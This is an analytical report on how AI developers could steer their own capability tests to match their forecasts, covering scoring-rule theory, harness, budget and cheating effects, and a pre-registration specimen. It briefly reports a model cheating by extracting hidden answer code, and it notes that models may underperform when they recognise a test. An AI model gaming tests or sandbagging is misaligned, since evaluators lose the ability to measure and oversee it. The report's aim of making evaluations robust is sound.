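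Suppose *q* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.5. A developer that pushes the result down whenever it can will get "reached" only when it lacks control and the neutral test would find a crossing, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it instead pushes the result up whenever it can, the probability of "reached" is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

| What the developer does | Forecast | How often the result is "reached" | Expected Brier score |
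|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the test alone | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Pushes down, but forecasts the neutral probability | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Pushes down and allows for it | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Pushes up and allows for it | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |

The developer does best by forecasting 20% and lowering the event's chance from 40% to match. Its forecast is then perfectly calibrated, and it has said nothing false about the result it expects. Its expected score is a third lower than if it had left the test alone, because an event with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance.

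Now imagine 100 forecasts like this one. A neutral test would find that 40 of the models had reached the threshold, but the developer reports only 20. This means that 20 of the 80 models it reports as "not reached" would have been found to reach the threshold on a neutral test, and they may go without the safeguards meant for them. Outsiders see only that the developer forecast 20% and that 20% of the models were reported to have reached the threshold, so the forecasts look well calibrated.

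This record is not enough to work out *q*, the neutral probability. A 20% rate of "reached" results fits a neutral probability of 20% with no interference, 40% with control over half the cases, or 80% with control over three-quarters of them. All three give the same forecast and the same expected score of 0.16. An outside forecaster who correctly put the neutral probability at 40% would get a worse score on the developer's announcements, 0.20, and rank below the developer despite knowing more about the models than the announcements reveal.

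Outsiders could estimate *q* much more precisely if they knew a limit on *m*. If the developer could decide at most one case in ten, a 20% rate of "reached" results would put *q* between about 11% and 22%. If the limit were one case in two, *q* could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

Interference has a cost, and including it shows that a developer can be tempted to interfere before it makes its forecast. In the example, steering improves the average score by 0.08 and requires the developer to change one result in five, so each changed result is worth 0.4*w*. Suppose *b* is zero and changing a result costs 0.3*w*. A developer that has honestly forecast 40% would gain only 0.2*w* from changing a result, so it will leave the result alone. But a developer that plans ahead will forecast 20% and then change results, because each change is worth 0.6*w* after that forecast.

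Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, study the same kind of planning in a more benign setting. A requester pays workers to photograph a place and wants to know in advance whether they will come by day or by night. One worker prefers day if it is sunny (70% likely), prefers night if it is rainy (10%), and has no preference if it is cloudy (20%). If she tosses a coin when it is cloudy, she has an 80% chance of working by day.

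But the requester also scores her prediction. Once she has predicted 80%, a scoring rule with a maximum payment of 5 pays her 4.85 for coming by day and 1.21 for coming at night, so she no longer wants to toss a coin when it is cloudy. She would do better to predict 90% and plan to come by day in cloudy weather too.

Oka and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the best prediction for such a worker is self-fulfilling. She has no reason to depart from her plan once she sees the weather, so on average her behaviour matches her prediction. They also show that this fails for some worker under every rule that isn't strictly proper. These results assume that the worker can find her best plan and is right about the chances of each kind of weather.

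The requester is happy with this outcome because he wanted a reliable schedule. But readers of a capability forecast want to know about the model, and a reliable prediction of what the developer will announce is a poor substitute for that.

### Forecasts that change the world by being published

The developer in the example acts on the outcome after making its forecast. A forecast can also change the outcome because people read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the newspaper has no other way to affect the outcome. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

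When developers resolve their own capability forecasts, the main problem is that they can affect the outcome by what they do after forecasting, although publishing the forecast might matter too. For example, a developer's staff might search harder for a dangerous ability after reading that the company expects to find one. If the developer's later behaviour follows predictably from its forecast, the probability of the event depends on the forecast, as it does with the bank.

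*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the simplest model. An event has an underlying probability, and publishing a forecast pulls that probability part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the underlying probability is 20% and the pull is a quarter of the distance. A forecaster who says 20% leaves the probability unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.16. One who says 5% lowers the probability to about 16% and has an expected score of about 0.149. The second forecaster has the better (lower) expected score, even though 5% matches neither the original probability nor the new one.

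Chan proves that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. Unless the underlying probability is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, the forecaster can expect a better score by reporting some other probability. The same holds in a second model, where extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's voters stay at home because victory looks assured.

Chan does find a rule that works, which is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary and penalise misreporting through audits. Because the salary is fixed, the forecaster gains nothing by changing the event and only has to avoid the penalty. However, the chance of failing an audit has to rise as the forecast gets further from the underlying probability. As Chan acknowledges, this assumes the auditor already knows something about that probability, when a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one.

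Oesterheld and colleagues instead judge honesty by whether a forecast, once made, matches the probability of the event. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. In the bank example, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% can all be fixed points, because each one leads to a bank run with that probability.

Even by this standard, strictly proper rules generally fail. If the outcome probabilities depend on the forecast in a smooth and reasonably general way, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. The errors can be substantial. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and the Brier score, the best forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. The cases were artificial and linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

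For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the principal knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event, some proper scoring rule will bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as the principal likes. But such a rule can make the rewards for accuracy extremely uneven. A human forecaster might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars depending on accuracy near two-thirds, but only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, so this approach seems not to work for a full probability distribution over crossing dates, one of the forms of estimate the EU Code allows.

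Boeken and colleagues consider a more practical idea, making the forecast conditional on the variable through which it affects the outcome. For example, a forecast of many Covid cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which then prevents the cases. The forecaster could instead predict the number of cases with distancing and the number without it. If publishing the forecast affects cases only through the decision on distancing, each prediction can be correct whatever the government decides.

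Conditional forecasts make an honest answer possible, but ordinary scoring rules still don't reward it. In one of the paper's examples, an event has a 50% chance under the first action and a 25% chance under the second, and a decision-maker picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks the first action, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 20% chance but is honest about the second, the decision-maker picks the second, and the forecaster expects a score of about 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The false forecast is never checked because the decision-maker doesn't take the first action.

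Boeken and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. When there is no restriction on how the forecast can affect which condition comes about, ordinary proper scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts, even for the condition that people observe. One of their two solutions is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. For this to work, the forecaster must care only about the payment, the decision-maker must follow the forecast in a known way, and the bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions.

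The second solution is more relevant to the steered test. An expected Brier score has two parts. If an event has probability *r* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first part measures the forecaster's error and the second measures how hard the event is to predict. Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters only on an estimate of the first part. In the example above, the honest developer's 0.24 and the steering developer's 0.16 consist entirely of the second part. Both developers would score zero, so steering would no longer improve the score.

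The developer would not earn a worse score, however, and would still get any outside benefit *b*. The method also needs at least two observations under each condition to estimate how unpredictable the event is. These are easy to get for daily traffic, but a particular model reaches a particular threshold at most once. Pooling several models would mean assuming that they had similar chances of reaching it.

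Competition between forecasters is another possible remedy. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that forecasters in a zero-sum contest, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss, have no incentive to steer a decision-maker towards more predictable actions. This deals with influence through advice, but a developer that controls the test can also affect the outcome through the test itself, which its rivals cannot do.

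Most of these repairs are meant to make the forecast match what happens, which the steering developer has already achieved. Its 20% forecast is a fixed point, and so would be a 70% forecast if the developer then pushed the probability of a crossing up to match. The public could not learn from either forecast that a neutral test would find a crossing 40% of the time.

### Paying forecasters not to interfere

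Some researchers have tried to discourage the interference itself. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worried that a prediction market, where people bet on future events, could reward harmful acts. A market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. The researchers describe every proper scoring rule that is "principal-aligned", meaning it never gives forecasters a reason to harm the principal.

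These rules can be expensive. In the worst case, a mechanism that protects the principal against *n* forecasters costs on the order of *n* times as much as one that does not. The model also assumes, as Oka and colleagues point out, that the forecasters care only about what the principal pays them. For an AI developer, that would mean setting *b* to zero, even though its commercial interests may be far larger than any payment for forecasting.

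It is also unclear what it would mean for a scoring rule to be aligned with the public here. Sabotaging a product launch affects whether the product succeeds, which the company cares about directly, while a weak test changes only what people believe about a model and leaves it just as dangerous. A rule that rewarded "not reached" results because the public prefers safe models would encourage weak tests.

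*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to a working solution, for a case that resembles the research intern. A worker and a manager predict when a software task will finish, and the worker also decides how hard to work. If the manager is scored only on accuracy and the worker scores higher when the forecast is longer, they can collude, with the manager predicting a late finish and the worker slowing down to match it.

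Their solution is to use a proper rule for the expected finishing time and to add a charge for every day the task takes. Take tasks that always last less than ten days, and let *f* be the forecast and *t* the actual time. One rule that fits their conditions pays both people

−20*t* + 2*tf* − *f*²,

where higher is better. For any given finishing time, the last two terms make the accurate forecast the best one, and the first term is large enough that finishing sooner always pays. If the task takes four days at full effort, a forecast of four days scores −64. A forecast of six days, followed by two days of dawdling, scores −84. A rule based on squared error alone would give both forecasts a perfect score.

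Bacon and colleagues characterise every differentiable rule that achieves accurate forecasts, shared information, full effort and no collusion at once. But they assume that a worker can claim a task is complete only when it is. The worker can therefore pretend to be slow but not fast, so the company needs to discourage interference in only one direction. They also assume that the worker has no outside reason to slow down.

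Neither assumption fits a developer that runs its own capability test. Suppose a regulator tried a similar approach and paid a developer an amount *s* whenever the test found that a model had reached the threshold. Pushing down would then pay only when

*w*(1 − 2*p*) + *b* − *s* > *c*.

But if *s* is too large, the developer will want to push up instead. The best payment would cancel *b* exactly, leaving only the incentive from the Brier score, which is never larger than *w* in either direction. The developer would then leave the test alone if *c* exceeded *w*. This would still hold if the regulator misjudged *b* by less than *c* − *w*, but the developer has no obvious reason to reveal what a "not reached" result is worth to it.

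The regulator cannot remove the remaining incentive to interfere without also removing the incentive to forecast accurately, because a score can only reward accuracy by making some results better for the forecaster than others. If the developer received the same score for either result, it would have no reason to interfere, but also no reason to state one probability rather than another. Scoring is therefore safest when little depends on the score or when the test is hard to influence. Having another party re-run the test could make it harder to influence.

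### Betting on an outcome one can change

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) uses a mathematical model to test whether prediction markets are safer because people with opposing views can bet against each other. In the model, employees bet on whether a project will finish on time, and each can pay to shift the odds of success. Everyone who bets on success tries to help the project, and everyone who bets against it tries to hinder it.

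Traders' efforts to push the project toward success or failure partly cancel, which wastes money, but they usually still affect the project overall. If two traders are equally cautious, the optimist pushes harder when the market puts the chance of success below 50%, and the pessimist pushes harder when it is above 50%. The market still gives managers information, but it also changes the project it is meant to forecast.

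The model conveniently assumes that traders treat the market price as fixed and that all of them know others can interfere. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave measuring how much manipulation occurs in real companies to later research. Even so, the comparison is not encouraging for AI. Outsiders can bet against a developer's forecast, but they can't counteract the developer's influence on a test that only it runs, so even the partial cancellation would disappear.

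The problem gets worse when traders also decide the result. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market in which two people trade in turn and then vote, and the payout depends on the average vote. Once the first trader has pushed the price above one-half, she does best by voting yes, whatever the other trader does.

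If the second trader is likely to take part, the first can split the profits with him. Under a quadratic scoring rule, such as the Brier score, she sets the price at 0.75 or 0.25. He then moves it to 1 or 0, and both vote for that outcome. The final price matches the result, but the second trader's vote doesn't depend on his own information about the question.

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, show how a market can get honest votes on an outcome from people who have bet on it. The market pays each voter for agreeing with a randomly chosen peer and funds the payments from trading fees. This works if the question is clear enough and each voter's stake is limited. A developer that resolves its own forecast has no peer whose vote can be compared with its own, and its stake may be very large.

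### Evidence from practice

These theorems show what a forecaster could gain by affecting the outcome, but not how often forecasters act on that incentive. Corporate prediction markets provide only indirect evidence. In *Corporate prediction markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed firm. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than that of expert forecasts. Google's markets had an optimism bias, and the inefficiencies at the firms generally shrank over time.

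This is good evidence that such markets can be useful, but it doesn't rule out interference. We would expect a lower squared error both from employees who knew more than the experts and from employees who helped their bets come true. An optimism bias doesn't settle the matter either. It means prices were too high compared with what happened, whereas successful steering would bring prices and results closer together.

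Company accounting is a closer parallel, because managers often forecast their firm's annual earnings and then have some discretion over the earnings they report. Much of that discretion comes from accruals, which record income and costs before or after the cash changes hands. For example, a manager who expects fewer customers to default on their bills can report a higher profit this year.

Kasznik (1999), in *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management*, examined whether managers use this discretion to move reported earnings towards their own forecasts. He found that firms at risk of missing a forecast tended to have unusually high accruals, which raised their reported earnings. The inequality predicts this behaviour when missing a forecast is damaging and adjusting the result is easy.

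The evidence is statistical because researchers cannot see what a firm would have reported without the forecast. They have to estimate a normal level of accruals and treat the rest as discretionary. If the estimate is poor, ordinary business changes can look like manipulation. The normal level plays the same role as *q* in the model of the steered test, and accounting researchers can estimate it because many firms publish comparable accounts every year. The few capability forecasts from AI developers don't provide a similar basis for comparison.

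There is no evidence in OpenAI's record that it steered a test to suit a forecast. Wanting its forecasts to be right would have given OpenAI a reason to make its precautionary High designations in biology and cyber, but so would ordinary caution, and the safeguards that came with them were presumably a burden to the company. OpenAI also had no formal score to protect, because it gave no probabilities.

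## How far choices in designing and running a test can move the result

A developer can steer a test only if its choices make a real difference to the result. It chooses the model version, the date, the tasks, the harness, the computing budget and the number of attempts. It also decides how hard to work on elicitation, how to treat cheating and where to set the pass mark.

Most of the good measurements of these effects come from outside organizations testing general abilities, such as writing software or solving puzzles. These measurements show how much room for choice a tester has, but they aren't evidence of misconduct.

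Several of the measurements are time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which we would expect the model to succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can handle, and says nothing about how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR runs the model several times on each of its software tasks, then fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a human expert time *t*:

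*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one-half when *t* equals *h*, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

### Which version of the model, and when

A named model usually exists in several versions, and testing an early one makes a result of "not reached" more likely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on two "cyber ranges", simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks. AISI found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete one range but not the other. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but the answer to "Can Mythos Preview complete both ranges?" changed from no to yes without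 a new model release.

A late test can give a correct forecast a bad score. Suppose a developer forecasts a 75% chance that its model will reach a threshold by 31 December. The model could pass the test on 1 December, but the developer doesn't run the test until 20 January, so the forecast scores 0.56 instead of 0.06. A forecast with no deadline would stay open until somebody ran the test.

Developers have much freedom over when they test. Under the chapter of the EU Code that Future of Life Institute reproduces, each signatory chooses the trigger points for lighter tests, such as elapsed time, computing used or stage of development. It must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market and in certain other circumstances. Outside testing can also be delayed, as METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon, and it skips some models. After its May 2026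 update, METR still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

A missing test can also make a forecast look better or worse than it was. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, their median forecast of the best score at the end of the year was 1.1, and the question resolved at 1.13. The 1.13 was Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had no scores, and Epoch AI thinks either could plausibly have done better, so the forecast may have been less accurate than it looks.

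The same survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so there is no answer to score the forecast against.

### Which tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on METR's full set of about 230 tasks. When METR (2026) left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, and some went up.

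Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate. But METR also considers it reasonable to use only the private tasks. If a developer set a threshold of eight hours on these tasks, as METR's template does for cyber, Opus 4.6 would be above it with the public tasks included and below it without them.

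Changing the tasks doesn't always matter this much. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task set with new testing software, and most new estimates fell within the old margins of error. But those margins are wide, partly because there are few long tasks. AISI's main set of cyber tasks, for example, has only six that take an expert eight hours or more.

### The harness, and a forecast about ARC-AGI-3

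Some of the largest measured effects come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize foundation, which created it, used a simple harness to compare models fairly.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the test harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to figure out the game again. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

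In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

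| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter at the "none" effort setting than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The effort setting made a large but inconsistent difference with the Standard harness and almost no difference with the Provider Adapter.

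The choice of harness could decide the forecast question "Will a model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" If the Provider Adapter counts, the answer is already yes. If only the Standard harness counts, 62.7% is not enough, and the question stays open until another result reaches 90% or the year ends. Someone who gave this a 10% chance in July, when Sol's score was 7.8%, would get a Brier score of 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, provided that no model reaches 90% on the Standard harness by the end of the year.

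Both readings are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. It plans to publish both results with clear labels. A forecasting question written before September would probably not have mentioned the Provider Adapter, so somebody would have to decide whether that result counts.

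The source used to resolve a question can also affect the result. In July, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* carried a note that it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every one of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had applied that rule to Astra, a question resolved from the leaderboard could not have counted Astra's score.

For a danger test, something like the Provider Adapter is probably the better choice, because a capable attacker would use the best setup available.

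Many changes of harness make little difference. In February, METR (2026) compared its default harnesses with two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It repeatedly resampled its results to see which setup came out ahead. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's harnesses plausibly already provided what the models needed, while ARC Prize's original harness removed a kind of memory that OpenAI's models rely on.

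### Elicitation and the bias towards "not reached"

Weak elicitation, whether in the harness, the prompts or further training, biases a danger test towards understating what a model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that evaluators who fail to draw out an ability may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have it. Weak elicitation can't cause the opposite error, because leaving out a useful tool can't give a model an ability it lacks. Leaked answers, however, can produce a false "reached" result.

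Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that the test detects the ability 70% of the time when the model has it and never reports it when the model doesn't. The chance of a "reached" result is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. After a "not reached" result, there is still about a 17% chance that the model has the ability (0.12/0.72).

A developer that knows how often its tests miss capabilities can forecast 28% and be perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for an accurate forecast of a perfect test. The developer therefore benefits in the same way as if it had deliberately made a positive result less likely, even if it never meant to influence the result.

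Nobody knows a model's true limit, so it is hard to know how often real tests miss an ability. Testers can only compare one setup with a better one, which shows the minimum that the weaker setup missed. There also seems to be much less recent public evidence on prompts and further training than on harnesses and budgets.

Before the main test, METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Outside evaluators still depend partly on the developer. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation as well as its own results. A model may also underperform on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested.

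### Computing budget

AISI and Irregular, which also tests models' cyber abilities, measured how more computing affects models' results. They counted the computing partly in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder reports a larger effect from a later AISI study, in which the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

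A low token budget therefore makes a cyber test more likely to result in "not reached", possibly much more likely. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it across a threshold. The example is hypothetical, but it seems realistic given the other figures.

The extra computing is cheap for a single attempt. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Testing gets expensive when many tasks are each run many times. An attacker who cares about one target doesn't need all those runs, so a test with a tight budget may miss attacks that a fairly poor attacker could afford.

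The effect may be smaller outside cybersecurity. AISI notes that METR's results suggest larger token budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks. But Mythos Preview was still improving on the cyber ranges at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to measure the most it could do.

### Number of attempts

If a model passes a task by succeeding at least once, allowing more attempts can raise its score but never lower it. For example, a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

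Real attempts at the same task aren't independent, because some tasks are too hard for a model. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. So it would pass about two-thirds of these tasks if one success were enough, but about one-third if it had to succeed every time.

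A user who wants a reliable assistant cares about the success rate on the first try, but an attacker who can try again without getting caught may need only one success. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on the harder cyber range, which would pass Anthropic's 2024 rule of one success in ten but fail a rule that required success half the time.

Published scores are often based on more than one attempt per task. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a benchmark of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with a success rate of about 70% per attempt could get this score.

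### Cheating, and a forecast about GPT-5.6 Sol

Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. METR calls this cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested on its ReAct harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

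METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways. Consider the question "Will GPT-5.6 Sol have a 50% time horizon above 16 hours?"

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Above 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) | No |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) | Yes |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Yes |

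If the question named METR's standard rule in advance, the central estimate would make the answer no, but the intervals around 11.3 hours and 71 hours both include 16 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so a cautious resolver could reasonably refuse to answer.

More than one rule is defensible. Counting cheating as success credits a model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure can make the model look weaker than it is, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for Sol on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software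 and research tasks, which makes 270 hours hard to believe.

The choice is even less clear in a cyber test. A model that breaks into the scoring system has cheated, but it may also have shown some of the ability the test was meant to detect.

### The pass mark and the analysis behind it

A higher pass mark makes a verdict of "reached" less likely. Under METR's curve, the 80% time horizon is the 50% horizon *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), so it is much shorter when β is small. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. The model could therefore be well past a threshold of "can do four-hour tasks" or well short of it, depending on whether the developer means 50% or 80% reliability.

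The statistical analysis also affects the result. In its March study, METR found that several other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Improving a model's results can even lower its measured horizon. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed its occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve could fall much more steeply on the long tasks.

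When a result is close to the pass mark, it may be unclear whether the model passed, even if everyone agrees on the method. In January, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Any pass mark between two and twenty hours falls inside that interval.

### Deliberate influence and ordinary judgement

A developer's choice of test settings can favour its forecast even if it wasn't thinking about the forecast when it chose them. The influence is deliberate if the developer chose a setting because of the result it would give. The difference is whether the developer would have chosen the same setting had it made the opposite forecast, which outsiders usually can't tell. It would be suspicious if a developer changed the settings after seeing an unwelcome result, or if it took much more care over harnesses for tests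 it wanted to pass than over those for tests of dangerous capabilities.

Testers can knowingly use a setting that lowers the score without acting in bad faith. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their cyber time horizons, and it says this understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon or compare them with older models.

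There is good evidence that developers make ordinary judgements that favour their own models. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, so it investigated the harness, and it recommends that people compare models using tests run with its preferred settings. Its technical argument is strong, because those settings match how people use its products. But a company is more likely to investigate a disappointing score than a pleasing one. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score may be welcome, so staff might be slower to check whether the harness was at fault.

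Developers also choose which result to put first. OpenAI gave 99.9% as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score when it announced the model. Many people then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning that the harnesses were different.

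There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has chosen test settings to make a capability forecast come true, and what we know about reporting is slight evidence against it. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the best 2025 score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, was 62%, and the actual figure was 82%. Epoch AI thinks the forecasts were too low partly because forecasters overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

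The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High. The question resolved as yes, although OpenAI described its decision as precautionary. Epoch AI thinks forecasters may have missed this in small part because they overestimated OpenAI's incentive to under-report.

This is fairly weak evidence of good conduct. It shows that companies reported some results that forecasters thought they might hide, but a survey like this can't detect unreported results. Outsiders also don't usually see the settings that a developer tried and discarded, where deliberate influence would be easiest to find.

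## Fixing the test before the result is known

A developer that has seen a score can choose the harness, pass mark or cheating rule that suits its forecast. Pre-registration removes that choice by having the developer deposit the test, the pass rule and the analysis with somebody else before anyone knows the result. Outsiders can later compare what the developer did with what it promised. This doesn't change the developer's motives, but it raises *c*, the cost of influencing the test in the earlier inequality, because a late change leaves a trace.

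### A specimen deposit

The specimen below is for an invented developer and uses the eight-hour cyber threshold from METR's template.

| Item | What the developer deposits on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event | The chosen model averages 50% or more on the secret tasks. Only this result settles the forecast. Applying safeguards as a precaution does not. |
| Forecast | 30% |
| Model | Of all models in use inside or outside the company on 1 June 2027, the one that scores highest on ten practice tasks, in the version with the fewest safeguards |
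| Tasks | 40 secret tasks and 20 in reserve, written by an outside group, each with a median expert time of seven to nine hours |
| Harness | The deposited one, plus up to two others that the developer deposits before anyone opens the tasks. The highest average counts. |
| Minimum elicitation | Three engineers spend six weeks on the practice tasks and log what they try. Each attempt gets 50 million tokens. |
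| Runs | Ten per task with each harness. The score is the average success rate across tasks. |
| Grading | A program checks whether the model reached the goal, and two outside reviewers read the record of every success. Cheating counts as failure. The report also gives the score without the cheating attempts. |
| Refusals and crashes | One rerun, then a failure. If the model refuses in more than 5% of attempts, the developer must supply a version that refuses less. |
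| Uncertainty | The report gives a 90% interval, but the central figure decides. |
| Dates | Testing starts by 14 June 2027. The developer publishes the result by 31 July, whatever it is. |
| No test | A Brier score of 1, whatever the forecast |

The event is worded to separate the forecast from the safety decision, whereas OpenAI's precautionary High designations combined them. Under the specimen, if the score is 35%, the company can take any precautions it wants and the forecast still resolves as "not reached".

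The companies' frameworks mostly lack this precision, so someone has to supply it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

The rule for choosing the model is hard to write. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a template for registering experiments that use language models, and recommends criteria precise enough for a third party to tell whether any new release qualifies. "Our next flagship model" would fail that standard, because the company decides which model to call its flagship.

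The log of elicitation work follows the suggestion in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) that researchers disclose how many prompts they tried before settling on one. Trying fifteen prompts isn't misconduct, but readers should know about it. A minimum number of weeks for elicitation can't guarantee good work, but it rules out a token effort.

The uncertainty rule always gives an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has mixed results on the rest, as METR found for GPT-5 on a group of shorter tasks. With 40 tasks, the 90% interval would extend about 11 points either side of the average. A score of 45% would settle the forecast as "not reached", even though there would be a fair chance that the model's true rate on such tasks is above 50%.

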